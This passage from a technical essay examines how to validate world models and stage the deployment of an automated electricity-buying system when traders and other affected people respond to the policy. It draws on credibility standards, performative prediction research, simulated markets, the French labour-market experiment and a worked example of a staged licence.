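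Engineers can check such a limit during operation. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors test whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the car switches to a backup system if they don't. The backup has to meet only a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions. A monitor for the city could stop the purchases at 3 a.m. once traders add more than £10, but only after the limit had failed. The backup policy would start in a market that had already adapted to the buyer, so the old records would also be a poor guide to how safe that policy is.

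### What credibility standards ask about the context of use

Engineers who rely on simulations already have standards for judging whether the evidence for a model fits its intended use. ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, covers computer models of medical devices. Developers first state the question the model should help answer and the model's context of use. They then assess the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. They need stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

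Under this standard, developers must assess applicability as well as agreement with experiments. That is, they must check whether the quantities and conditions in the validation tests are relevant to the context of use. For example, a model of a heart valve might match laboratory tests in a rigid tube but poorly predict the valve's behaviour in a flexible artery.

NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, includes an assessment of factors such as validation, the source of the input data, uncertainty and how the model has been used before. Analysts should also state the model's limits of operation, the range of conditions outside which its accuracy is unknown, and they have to flag results outside these limits.

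Under both standards, people describe the context of use before they assess the evidence. But when they use a world model to justify a policy, deploying that policy can change the conditions they described. The table uses entries from both standards to show how this would affect a credibility record for the city's price model.

| Entry in the record | After the AI system starts buying |
|---|---|
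| Correctness of the code and calculations | Unchanged |
| Origin of the data | The records are as accurate as before, but come from a market without the new buyer |
| Validation result | The average error of £2 still applies to the old market; the error in the new one is unknown |
| Applicability | Weaker, because no trader in the validation data expected the nightly purchases |
| Uncertainty | Too small, unless it includes a range of responses by traders |
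| Limits of operation | Demand and fuel prices may stay within the old limits while traders' behaviour does not |
| History of use | Earlier successes involved a different policy, and later ones may partly result from the model's own influence |
| Influence on the decision | Greater, if the licence replaces the judgement of the people who used to buy the power |

The limits of operation are probably the easiest entry to get wrong. Engineers would normally list measurable variables, such as temperature, demand and the price of gas, but these could all stay within their usual ranges on the night traders first raise their offers because they expect the city to buy. The record should therefore also list the policy itself as a condition, along with limits on the scale of its use.

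A new policy would then require a new assessment of applicability, even if the code and the weather were the same. A system that retrains every week would need a new assessment every week. The engineers could instead validate the model for a family of similar policies, if they had evidence that traders respond to all of them in nearly the same way.

Refitting the model to the new market would update the validation result but could weaken the evidence in another way. Wang and colleagues write that when a world model is used to evaluate a system, the value of the evidence depends partly on whether the model is sufficiently independent of that system. After a year of operation, the city's newest price records would come mainly from a market shaped by the buyer's choices. If the buyer had avoided 6 p.m. all year, those records would contain no large purchase by the city at that hour, and the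 refitted model would have little basis for judging a policy that makes one.

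## Building the response into the world model

The city's verifier can cover traders' responses only if someone predicts what those responses might be. Such a prediction is harder to check than an ordinary price forecast. According to one long-standing argument, it is impossible to check for many social systems.

### When a model can be validated

Hodges and Dewar made this argument in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, a 1992 report for the American research organisation RAND. They set four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model of it, which DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, list as follows:

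- People can observe and measure the situation.
- Its structure stays constant over time.
- It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
- People can collect enough data to test the model's predictions.

DeCarolis and colleagues found that large models of energy and the economy fail all but the last of these conditions. These models may project 30 years ahead, so a planner would have to wait 30 years to check them. In the meantime, new technology and changing national priorities alter the structure of the system, and political events outside the model affect the results. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) had already concluded that energy forecasts fail the two conditions about constancy.

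The city's price model does better, because the engineers can compare its forecasts with 8,760 hourly prices a year. But it also fails on constancy, because traders' expectations change once the buyer arrives, and the model has no variable for them.

Hodges and Dewar did not conclude that people should discard such models. A year earlier, *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) had listed legitimate uses for models that have failed tests or cannot be tested. An analyst can use one to organise data, stimulate ideas, illustrate an idea for a client or train people. These four uses do not require accurate predictions. The other two are closer to what a licence to act needs.

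One is to run an automatic system and judge it by its results. A US Air Force program called DRIVE scheduled repairs as if parts failed more predictably than decades of data show. Early results from one depot suggested that it worked anyway. Hodges accepts these results as evidence because they came from a real depot. He warns against testing such a system in a simulation that shares its assumptions, since that is the easiest possible test. A city runs this kind of test when it tries out its buyer against simulated traders who never adapt.

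The other is an *a fortiori* argument. In a combat simulator called JANUS, weapons always work as advertised, so an army can reject a weapon that fails even there, but success in JANUS is no reason to buy one. Similarly, the city could reject a policy that exceeds the budget even with traders who never adapt, provided that adaptation can only make matters worse. Adaptation can also help, since a power station that keeps running overnight for a regular customer may lower its price, so even this modest argument requires some knowledge of the response.

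Whether the structure stays constant, though, depends on what counts as structure. When the buyer arrives, the price curve may change while the traders' wish to make money does not. Modellers who try to predict an unseen response therefore look for something that will stay the same under the new policy.

### Deriving the response from goals and costs

The most direct approach is to assume what people want and what each option would require of them, then calculate what they will do. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit applicants this way. The great advantage of this approach is that it can predict how people will respond to a policy nobody has tried.

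The trading firm from the earlier example needs 20 nights of purchases at the same hour to recover the £20,000 it spends on analysing the city's buyer. The city's engineers therefore let the buyer use the same hour for 19 nights and then switch to another. Their model predicts that no trader will pay for the analysis.

If the analysis costs £18,000, it pays for itself after 18 nights, and every trader who reasons as the model assumes will do it. A 10% error in this one cost is enough to change the outcome from no response to a full response. The outcome is this sensitive partly because the engineers wanted to use the cheapest hour for as long as possible, so their search led them to the limit of what was safe according to the model, where a small error matters most.

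Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) proved in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for a broad class of costs, a small mistake about what it costs people to change their features can, in the worst case, leave a classifier with only trivial accuracy. They propose choosing the classifier that performs best under the least favourable cost in a plausible range. The city could do the same. If the analysis might cost between £10,000 and £30,000, the buyer would have to switch hours after nine nights.

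Real traders also differ from one another. A few might start the analysis after a week and others never, so the total response would grow gradually and any single cost estimate would matter less. But the engineers would then need to know how costs vary across traders, which they are even less likely to find in price records.

### Fitting a simplified distribution map

The city could instead ignore the traders' motives and estimate how prices depend on its policy. Lin and Zrnic (2024) analyse this approach in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*. The developer deploys several models, records the data that follow each deployment, fits a simple distribution map and then picks the model with the lowest performative risk according to that map. Lin and Zrnic assume that the map may be wrong and ask how much worse the chosen model is as a result.

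Suppose power costs £60 at every hour except 3 a.m., and that trials with different amounts suggest a 3 a.m. price of

£40 + £0.05 × megawatts moved

Moving θ megawatts then saves 20θ − 0.05θ² pounds a night, which reaches a maximum of £2,000 at 200 megawatts. If the true price differs from this line by up to £2 in either direction, moving 200 megawatts still saves at least £1,600, and no other amount could save more than £2,420. The simplified map therefore costs the city at most £820 a night compared with the best policy.

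More generally, if the fitted map's estimate of each model's risk is off by at most Δ, the chosen model's risk is at most 2Δ higher than the best model's, because the map may underestimate the first by Δ and overestimate the second by Δ. The error from estimating the map's parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n observations, but more data don't reduce the error from using the wrong kind of map. Lin and Zrnic show that using the wrong kind of map can still be far better than searching without one, as long as the map isn't too badly wrong. Methods that assume nothing about the response need so many deployments that a decent approximation often does better.

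The weak point is the £2, which has to hold for every policy the city considers, including those it has never tried. Suppose the trials covered 10, 20 and 30 megawatts, and traders ignore any buyer below 50 megawatts but add £12 for a larger one. The line fits all three trials perfectly. But at 200 megawatts the price is £62, and the city loses £400 a night instead of saving £2,000.

### Combining the effects of past policy changes

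In macroeconomics, *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) gives a way to predict the effect of a new policy rule from surprises that occurred under the old one. In the case of a central bank, it assumes that households and firms respond to present and expected future interest rates, but not to which rule produces them. Under this assumption, a new rule has the same effect as the old rule plus a set of surprises that lead people to expect the rates they would expect under the new rule.

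A hypothetical central bank raises interest rates by 0.6 percentage points for each point of inflation above its target, and wants to know what would happen if it raised them by a full point instead. The first three rows of the table contain invented measurements taken under the 0.6-point rule.

| Effect in percentage points | Rates, this year | Rates, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
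|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in oil prices | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rate rise announced for next year | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Oil prices plus half of each surprise | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

In the last row, rates rise by exactly one point per point of inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. The new rule would therefore have kept inflation 1.7 points above target, instead of 2.0, after the rise in oil prices. The economist gets this answer without knowing why people responded as they did, and the Lucas critique does not invalidate it as long as the starting assumption is correct.

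The method identifies the effects of rules that the measured surprises can reproduce. If the economist had measured only the surprise rise this year, they could make rates follow the new rule this year but not next year. An exact answer generally needs a separate surprise for every future date. Researchers have only a few, so McKay and Wolf also show how to find the combination that comes closest to the new rule.

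Effects must also scale proportionally and add together, which is plausible for modest changes but not for a change of regime. The starting assumption fails if the rule changes what people can infer from what they see, as happened to Lucas's firms when inflation became more variable. Past surprises would not have revealed this.

A sudden purchase by the city on a cold night resembles the unannounced rate rise, and a purchase that traders have known about for weeks resembles the announced one. Five years of price records may contain hundreds of sudden purchases but none that traders expected. If a neighbouring city once published a schedule of its night-time purchases, prices from those months would help the engineers more than another five years of ordinary records.

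### Three simulators with the same past

A more ambitious way to predict the response is to build a simulated market whose participants react to the new policy. Different simulators can reproduce the past equally well, so doing this is not enough reason to trust one.

Suppose all the extra demand at 3 a.m. in the city's records came from sudden cold and power station failures, so traders never expected it. Engineers build three simulators, each starting from a price of £40 plus £0.05 for every extra megawatt. In the first, traders ignore their expectations. In the second, they add another £0.04 per megawatt of demand they expected, because they know the buyer will come anyway. In the third, they subtract £0.02 per megawatt they expected, because a power station can avoid the cost of restarting if its operator expects a sale.

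Expected extra demand was zero on every night in the records, so all three produce the same price for every hour. They fit the recorded averages, volatility and number of extreme prices equally well, and no statistical test on these records can distinguish them. Their prices differ once the city buys 300 megawatts every night and traders come to expect it.

| Traders' reaction to expected demand | Price in the records at 300 extra megawatts | Price once traders expect the buyer | Cost of the city's purchase |
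|---|---|---|---|
| None | £55 | £55 | £16,500 |
| Raise their offers | £55 | £67 | £20,100 |
| Lower their offers | £55 | £49 | £14,700 |

With a limit of £18,000 per purchase, a verifier using the first or third simulator would approve the policy, and one using the second would reject it.

The problem also affects models of physical systems, such as groundwater models. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that agreement with observations only partially confirms a model, because other models could give the same results. But the three simulators disagree about exactly the behaviour that the new policy brings out.

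Analysts who cannot decide between simulators can use all of them. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) recommend running an uncertain model across the whole range of plausible assumptions, varying them together rather than one at a time, to see which conclusions hold. They would call such a model "valid for exploratory analysis", a deliberately weaker label than "valid". An earlier RAND publication, *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), proposes validating the research strategy, including how analysts choose the collection of models and which cases they run, instead of the model.

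In the electricity example, a purchase of 248 megawatts costs less than £18,000 in all three simulators. This is a better reason to approve it than success in any one simulator, but the result depends on which simulators are included. If real traders add £0.08 per expected megawatt, the purchase costs about £17,900, still under £18,000, but if they add £0.10, it costs over £19,000.

### What developers have tested simulated economies against

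For decades, modellers have simulated economies with participants that usually follow simple rules. With large language models, these participants can now read news, form beliefs and explain their decisions. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine such participants into an economic world model. The model's state includes prices, wealth and what each household, firm or bank believes. At every step, participants update their beliefs and act, their actions together determine the new prices, and the rules of the market may change in response.

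Unlike the city's price model, this design has a variable for the traders' expectations, but including them doesn't make them realistic. In their survey of existing systems, Han and colleagues found that few had validated economic mechanisms or a lasting connection to real observations. They also say that ranking higher on their six-level capability scale does not by itself guarantee consistent predictions about untried policies.

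*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a model can match historical statistics. It describes a neural network with 524 million parameters, trained on billions of orders and cancellations for more than 9,000 US shares. The network generates an order, a simulated exchange executes it, and the new price influences the next order. The resulting returns have the main features of real ones: extreme movements are much more common than under a normal distribution, volatile periods cluster together, and past returns barely help to predict the next one. The errors were two to three times smaller than those of an established statistical model of order arrivals. Although it was trained only on US shares, the network also worked on Japanese and Chinese ones, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

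Success in a foreign market is stronger evidence than another good fit to American data, because it suggests the network has learned something general about trading. But all these tests compare the simulator with what traders did in markets as they were. The three electricity simulators would also score identically on all of these statistics. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues suggest using their simulator to study how a large order moves prices. A useful test for that purpose would compare its predictions with the measured effects of real large orders.

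Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* that developers have also mostly judged simulated markets of language-model traders by their similarity to history. The researchers tried something different in five small markets where ten language-model traders each dealt in a Chinese industry index. Every morning they announced a reference level for the index to all the traders, without telling them to follow it. The levels came from the index's real path in one run and from its mirror image, which fell whenever the real index had risen, in another.

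A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the simulated index followed the announced path. Without news, the score was 0.92 for the real path and 0.88 for the mirror image. The announcement raised the first score by 0.31 and the second by 0.42. The simulators followed a path that never happened almost as well as the real one, so they were not just replaying history.

This is an intervention, but only inside the simulator. Nobody knows how real investors would have responded to the same announcements, and they might well have responded less. The response also depended heavily on the traders' instructions. The average score was 0.89 when three traders looked at price patterns and seven looked at companies' fundamentals, but 0.36 when all of them looked at price patterns. A developer could therefore make the simulated market more or less responsive by changing the mixture of traders.

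*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of real responses. It simulates an online marketplace in which AI agents run a company. Customers search, see a page of results with advertisements, click on some products and buy a few. Rival companies may match a price cut. The designers took some of these mechanisms from published research and others from *Capitalism II*, a commercial computer game. They can save the state of the market and replay it with a different decision.

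Zeng and colleagues want more than a realistic snapshot of the market. They want the simulated response to each business decision to agree with empirical studies on its direction and timing, who gains and who loses, and whether one result improves at the expense of another. They report that the simulated market's responses are consistent with such studies. These studies are a much better target than historical averages because they measured what happened after real companies acted.

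Zeng and colleagues compare patterns rather than amounts because the size of an effect varies between products and periods. A simulator in which sales fall by 2% after a price rise and one in which they fall by 20% could therefore both pass. The researchers also use these comparisons to find and repair missing mechanisms. This is sensible, but a study that has guided a repair is no longer an independent test of the repaired simulator. In addition, the companies in these studies were run by people, so their customers and rivals were not responding to a company run by AI agents.

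### Forecasts tested on a real change of policy

*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator's predictions with what happened after a large retailer changed its stock-ordering policy. The retailer needs to forecast how many goods will arrive at its warehouses, but records of past arrivals are a poor guide when the ordering policy is new.

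The researchers, who work at Amazon, used past records of customer demand, prices and suppliers' delivery times to calculate what the new policy would have ordered and how stocks would have changed. They repeated this for many versions of an internal charge that discourages orders when warehouse capacity is short. They then trained a forecasting model on the simulated arrivals. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on real arrivals under earlier policies. They tested both models on real arrivals under the new policy, which were in neither model's training data.

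They did this for two past deployments of different policies. The first covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the second covered about 100,000 for three months. The table shows the average percentage error for total arrivals.

| Deployment | Training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simulation of the new policy | 13.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
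| First | Records from earlier policies | 15.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| Second | Simulation of the new policy | 12.7% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Second | Records from earlier policies | 25.6% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 25.2% |

The advantage in the first deployment is small compared with the margins of error, about three points either way. In the second deployment, simulated data from the right policy were clearly better than real data from the wrong one. Wang and colleagues think the second policy may have differed more from what came before. After the first four weeks, they also began correcting the forecasts with real arrivals as these came in. This reduced the error at the three-week horizon in the second deployment from 9.4% to 6.9%, though it didn't help at every horizon.

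The forecasts of the total were good even though the simulator was often wrong about individual products. In the first deployment, real weekly orders for a product were typically about 70% of the simulated ones, and the simulation explained only about a quarter of the variation in them. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every detail to produce useful training data. The details may matter more for a safety specification, because forecasts with an average error of 12% over many weeks can still be far off in the one week when a warehouse overflows.

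The result also covers an easier kind of response than the one the city faces. The simulator mostly had to predict how the retailer's own ordering policy would behave, and the retailer has that policy on its computers. The simulator replayed demand, prices and delivery times from the records, as if customers and suppliers would behave the same way whatever the retailer ordered.

Wang and colleagues could check this assumption because the first deployment was randomised, with some products on the new policy and others on the old one. Prices and purchasing costs did not clearly differ between the two groups. Demand and suppliers' delivery times differed slightly, but by more than chance would explain, and the researchers say this needs further investigation. In the electricity market, replaying suppliers' delivery times would correspond to replaying the traders' old offers, which would leave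 out the response that the city most needs to predict.

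## Measuring the response through gradual deployment

The city could also let its system buy small amounts at first and watch how traders respond. Neither the old records nor a simulator can supply this evidence, because it comes from a market that the system's purchases have changed. But every increase in purchases exposes the city to a response nobody has seen yet, so the engineers need a rule for how large each increase may be.

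### A rule for how far to relax

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, provide such a rule for systems with a single adjustable setting. A bank, for instance, might automatically approve every application with a predicted default risk below some cutoff and send the rest to its staff. The loss it wants to limit is the share of all applications that it approves automatically and that end in default. With a cutoff of zero, the bank approves nothing automatically and this loss is zero. It starts there, collects data, and raises the cutoff only as long as

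observed loss + sampling margin + guard ≤ limit

The observed loss is what the new cutoff would have produced among the latest applicants. The sampling margin accounts for the limited number of them the bank has seen. The guard accounts for applicants responding to the new cutoff. It equals the increase in the cutoff times τ, the most the bank thinks this response can add to the loss per unit of change in the cutoff.

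Suppose the limit is 10%, the sampling margin is two percentage points and τ is 0.5. Among any fixed group of applicants, each extra point of cutoff lets through another 0.3 points of defaults. The applicants' real response adds only 0.1 points, but the bank doesn't know this. Leaving aside chance variation, the first four rounds look like this:

| Round | New cutoff | Observed loss | Sampling margin | Guard | Loss after the response |
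|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 6.8% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 7.5% |

The increases halve each time, so the cutoff approaches 20% and the loss approaches 8%. The bank stops when the next increase would be smaller than a minimum it chose in advance.

Li and colleagues prove that if τ is at least as large as the real sensitivity, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays within the limit at every setting the bank deploys. The bank chooses δ. The guarantee covers the loss on the data that each setting brings about, so it is a statistical counterpart of the self-consistent certificate. It also covers the period just after a change, before anyone has responded. The final setting is not needlessly strict, because its expected loss is no more than a chosen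 distance below the limit.

The main step of the proof is short. Let γ be the real sensitivity. Unless the sample is unusually misleading,

loss after the response ≤ observed loss + sampling margin + γ × increase

The rule keeps the sum of the observed loss and the sampling margin at or below the limit minus τ × increase. The loss after the response is therefore at most the limit minus (τ − γ) × increase, so it stays within the limit whenever τ ≥ γ.

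The sampling margin has to be wide enough for every round at once. If the bank accepted a 5% chance of error in each of 20 rounds, and the errors were independent, it would have a 64% chance of making at least one. Li and colleagues therefore divide δ by the largest number of rounds the procedure could take. With δ at 10% and the simplest of their formulas, planning for 100 rounds instead of one makes the margin only about 60% wider.

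They also define sensitivity by how far the distribution of losses moves, not the distribution of the data. That helps with safety specifications, which usually limit the probability of a bad event. The earlier bound on performative error failed for such events because the loss jumps from 0 to 1. Here the engineers only need to know how fast the probability of the event can rise. (The proof formally requires a loss that varies continuously with the setting, but Li and colleagues say that it extends easily to losses with jumps.)

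### The credit simulation and its assumptions

Li and colleagues tested the method on the public credit data that Perdomo and colleagues had used. Each round had 2,000 applicants, the limit on the loss was 0.3, and δ was 0.1. About 43% of the applicants later had serious payment problems, so approving everyone would have produced a loss of 0.43. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic approval, without becoming any safer.

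The sensitivity in this simulation is at most 1.38. Bad risks make up 43% of applicants, and any one-point band of predicted risk contains at most 3.2% of them, so moving the cutoff by one point changes the result for at most 1.38% of all applicants. With guards above this value, the procedure stayed within the limit and ended close to it. Smaller guards often worked too. More than the permitted 10% of runs failed only when τ fell to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated sensitivity was probably several times larger than necessary. A larger guard requires more and smaller steps.

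However, Li and colleagues could calculate 1.38 only because they had written the formula for the applicants' response themselves. A real bank has no such formula, and Li and colleagues suggest that it use knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. In the table's example, suppose the real response adds a full point of loss for every point of cutoff, twice what the bank assumed. The first increase then leads to a loss of 13%. The bank makes this increase, the largest one, before it has any data on how applicants respond.

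The method also needs a starting point with no loss. A bank can send every application to its staff, but the city can't stop buying electricity, and even the old supplier's steady purchases carried some risk of a shortage. This seems the least serious of the assumptions. The proof uses it to ensure the first setting is within the limit, and a long record well below the limit could probably do the same.

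A more serious assumption is that the loss after each change depends only on the current setting. The guard covers only the response to the latest increase, so the observed loss must already include the full response to all earlier ones. Suppose the bank's τ is right, and the real response adds 0.5 points of loss per point of cutoff. If the bank waits until everyone has responded to the first cutoff of 10%, it observes a loss of 8% and stops there. If it measures the loss when only a tenth of the response has appeared, it observes 3.5% and raises the cutoff to 15.6%. The loss then climbs to 12.5%.

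In the simulation, the bank knows whether each applicant would have repaid. In practice, it never learns this about the people its staff rejected, and defaults among those it approved may take years to appear. It therefore has to estimate part of the observed loss with another model.

The average loss can also be low when a few losses are very large. Li and colleagues extend the method to the average of the worst 10% of losses, but the guard must then be ten times as large, because the whole response could occur in those cases. For this version they used the original data, in which only 6.4% of people had serious payment problems. The sensitivity was at most 0.205, so the guard had to be at least 2.05, and each round needed 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000.

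### When the pilot group differs from everyone else

The bank deployed its system gradually by applying a cautious setting to all its applicants and then relaxing it. Developers more often give the finished system to a small group, see how it performs, and then release it to everyone. This adds a problem, since the small group may respond differently from the rest.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well results from a sample carry over to the population when the sample, the population or both respond to the predictions. In one example, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers respond in ways that make the predictions come true, while the other drivers respond in ways that make them wrong.

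Suppose a model's predictions would be right for 80% of people if nobody responded, and 3% of people respond. If everyone who responds in the pilot group changes their behaviour to match the model's prediction, its accuracy there rises to 83%. If everyone who responds in the wider population changes theirs to contradict it, its accuracy there falls to 77%. The pilot then overstates accuracy in the wider population by six points, twice the response rate, and recruiting more people like those in the pilot wouldn't reduce the error.

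Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the gap between a model's loss in the sample and its loss in the population. Part of each limit comes from sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of people in the sample who changed, so a larger sample with the same share does not reduce it. They assume only that the response varies smoothly with the model and the earlier data. Unlike Performative Risk Control, their theory also covers cases where earlier deployments still affect the world, although the limit can then grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

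They illustrate this with records of people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. An employment agency might predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at high risk. If the training works, the predictions will become less accurate. After 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 of the 60,147 people. For a model refitted to the changed records, the loss in the population is at most about 0.30 higher than the loss in the sample, with 95% confidence. The response accounts for 0.29 of this bound and sampling for 0.01.

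On the scale used here, a forecast of 50% for everybody has a loss of 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.45 in the sample could therefore have a loss of 0.75 in the population, which is worse than that forecast. This calculation still assumes that the population outside the sample doesn't respond.

Rodemann and colleagues call the example only an illustration, because the records contain no predictions. Nobody knows how many of the 1,816 people changed because an agency had assessed them and how many would have changed anyway. The 0.29 is also a worst-case limit, not a measured error. It is best read as showing how little one can guarantee from a sample when only 3% of its members change, for unknown reasons.

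In another calculation, Rodemann and colleagues simulated an agency that trains between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that the training always leads to a job. The more people the agency trained, the weaker the guarantee for its predictions became. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a group and learning from it. Their result concerns only the guarantee, so the predictions themselves might remain accurate. But an agency that helps many people can't expect a strong guarantee from its records unless it also knows something about how the training works.

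The paper recommends keeping the first model, fitted before anyone responded, and using the later rounds to estimate how many people respond. In the German records, a response rate of 3.0% in the sample implies a rate of at most 3.1% in the population, with 95% confidence. This bound holds if the sample is random, which a pilot limited to Bavaria or San Francisco is not. The response rate also does not show in which direction people will change, and the worst case depends on that direction.

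### Why small pilots miss effects of scale

A pilot can give misleading results, even with a randomly chosen group, if the effect on each person depends on how many others take part. Suppose 100 people compete for 30 jobs, and a counselling programme helps ten of them. Four of the ten find a job, and the other 90 people share the remaining 26 jobs, so the programme seems to raise the chance of finding a job from 29% to 40%. But if it helps all 100, there are still only 30 jobs, and everyone's chance is 30%, as it was before the programme.

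*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment in France that tested for this. Private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. The researchers first randomly chose what share of the eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), and then randomly chose the individuals within each market.

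After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same market. An ordinary trial would have produced this figure. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in markets where nobody had received one. The offer therefore improved a person's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme. According to a 2013 briefing by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the advantage over others in the same market had disappeared after 12 months. In very competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than those in markets without the programme.

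A comparison within one market overstates the programme's benefit because it measures success against people whom the programme has harmed. It also leaves the harm to those people out of the total. In a small pilot, this harm is very hard to notice because it is spread across many people. In the example with 30 jobs, each of the 90 others lost only about one percentage point.

In the French experiment, the harm to people without an offer was statistically significant only at the 10% level in the full sample. Crépon and colleagues also could not show that this harm grew with the share of people who received an offer, perhaps because even 235 markets were too few. The experiment is therefore better evidence that displacement happens than of how it grows with scale. The programme's effect on ineligible people is unknown because the researchers had no data on them.

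The German petrol stations show even more clearly why scale matters, since margins in two-station markets didn't change until both stations had adopted the software. A useful trial therefore has to vary the share of users between whole markets, as the French experiment did, and leave some markets untouched.

### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

When a developer retrains between stages, a chance error in one stage affects the data in the next. A bank that happens to overestimate default risk may set its interest rates too high and drive away some safe borrowers, and the next model will learn from those who remain. An ordinary confidence interval describes only the random variation in the latest data.

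Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how such errors accumulate when a developer retrains repeatedly. In a later paper with nearly the same title, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the method. For a model with one parameter, suppose that a small error in the deployed model moves the next refit by g times as much. With a large sample in every round, the variance of the estimate follows

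next variance = g² × current variance + variance from new data

If new data adds the same variance each time, the total variance settles at 1/(1 − g²) times that amount. The correct interval is then only 2% wider than the ordinary one for g = 0.2, but 22% wider for g = 0.57. At g = 0.57, an ordinary 95% interval contains the right value only about 89% of the time.

Gao and colleagues found almost exactly this in a simulated lending market where g was about 0.57. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with 10,000 borrowers per round. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the model that unlimited data would have produced in the same round, and how often they contained the performatively stable model.

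| Method | Round | Contains that round's model | Contains the stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to the first data | 1 | 95.0% | 4.4% |
| Retraining, ignoring earlier errors | 20 | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| Retraining, including earlier errors | 20 | 94.7% | 96.6% |

After one round, the bank has a narrow interval that is correct for the old borrowers but almost always wrong about where retraining will lead. The intervals for the stable model in the last two rows allow for how much further retraining will move the model.

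In other tests the response was much weaker, and earlier errors hardly mattered. One test used a language model with a fast and a slow way of answering questions. A small program chose between the two for each of five attempts at a question, then learned from the attempt that scored best, so its own choices shaped its training data. Although g was only about 0.07, an interval from the first round still missed the stable model about 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

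A developer can estimate g from data by deploying slightly different versions of a policy at the same time and comparing the results. Li, Li and colleagues give the example of charging slightly different prices in different local markets. The developer needs one extra version for each parameter, so the method suits policies with only a few parameters, such as a tax rate or a credit cutoff.

Such a test could replace part of the guesswork in choosing τ, but it measures only the response to small changes around the current policy. *Performative Risk Control* requires a limit that holds across the whole range of settings. On the Millennium Bridge, for example, ten more people were enough to turn a barely noticeable response into a strong one. Small price differences also reveal little if the local markets share traders or the traders take a year to respond.

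### What a staged licence would have to contain

These results suggest what a licence to act would have to specify if the city's buyer grew in stages. Suppose the system already buys 100 megawatts at 3 a.m., the average price is £48 per megawatt-hour, and the city wants to keep it below £60. The sampling margin is £3. Each extra megawatt raises the price by £0.05 through the additional demand, and the engineers assume that traders' response adds at most another £0.10. The next stage can then add at most

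(60 − 48 − 3) / (0.05 + 0.10) = 60 megawatts

| Term | Entry for the next stage |
|---|---|
| Permitted scale | Up to 160 megawatts, with no other city using the same software |
| Assumed sensitivity | Traders add at most £0.10 per extra megawatt, with the evidence for this figure |
| Stopping rule | Return to 100 megawatts if the larger purchases raise the average price by more than £9 |
| Comparison group | Several randomly chosen periods of some weeks at 100 megawatts |
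| Expiry | After 18 months, or as soon as the buying policy changes |

The engineers measured the response to a single buyer, so the permitted scale has to count other users' purchases as well. If a second city installs the software, the price can exceed £60 even if the first city keeps to its 160 megawatts.

The £9 in the stopping rule is the expected £3 from additional demand plus the £6 that the engineers allowed for the traders. A larger rise would mean that an assumption behind the licence is false, even if the price is still below £60. The engineers have to set this figure and the dates of their checks in advance. Otherwise they could wait for a good month and use it to justify expanding. Accuracy alone would be a poor criterion for stopping, because a model's score can improve while its use does harm.

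To apply the stopping rule, the engineers need the comparison group to tell how much of a price rise the buyer caused. The French researchers could compare whole labour markets, but a city that buys in a single national market has no unaffected market to compare with. Returning to 100 megawatts for a few weeks at a time is a weaker substitute. It separates the buyer's effect from a change in gas prices, but traders who have learned to expect the larger purchases may keep their offers high during those weeks. The comparison would then understate the response.

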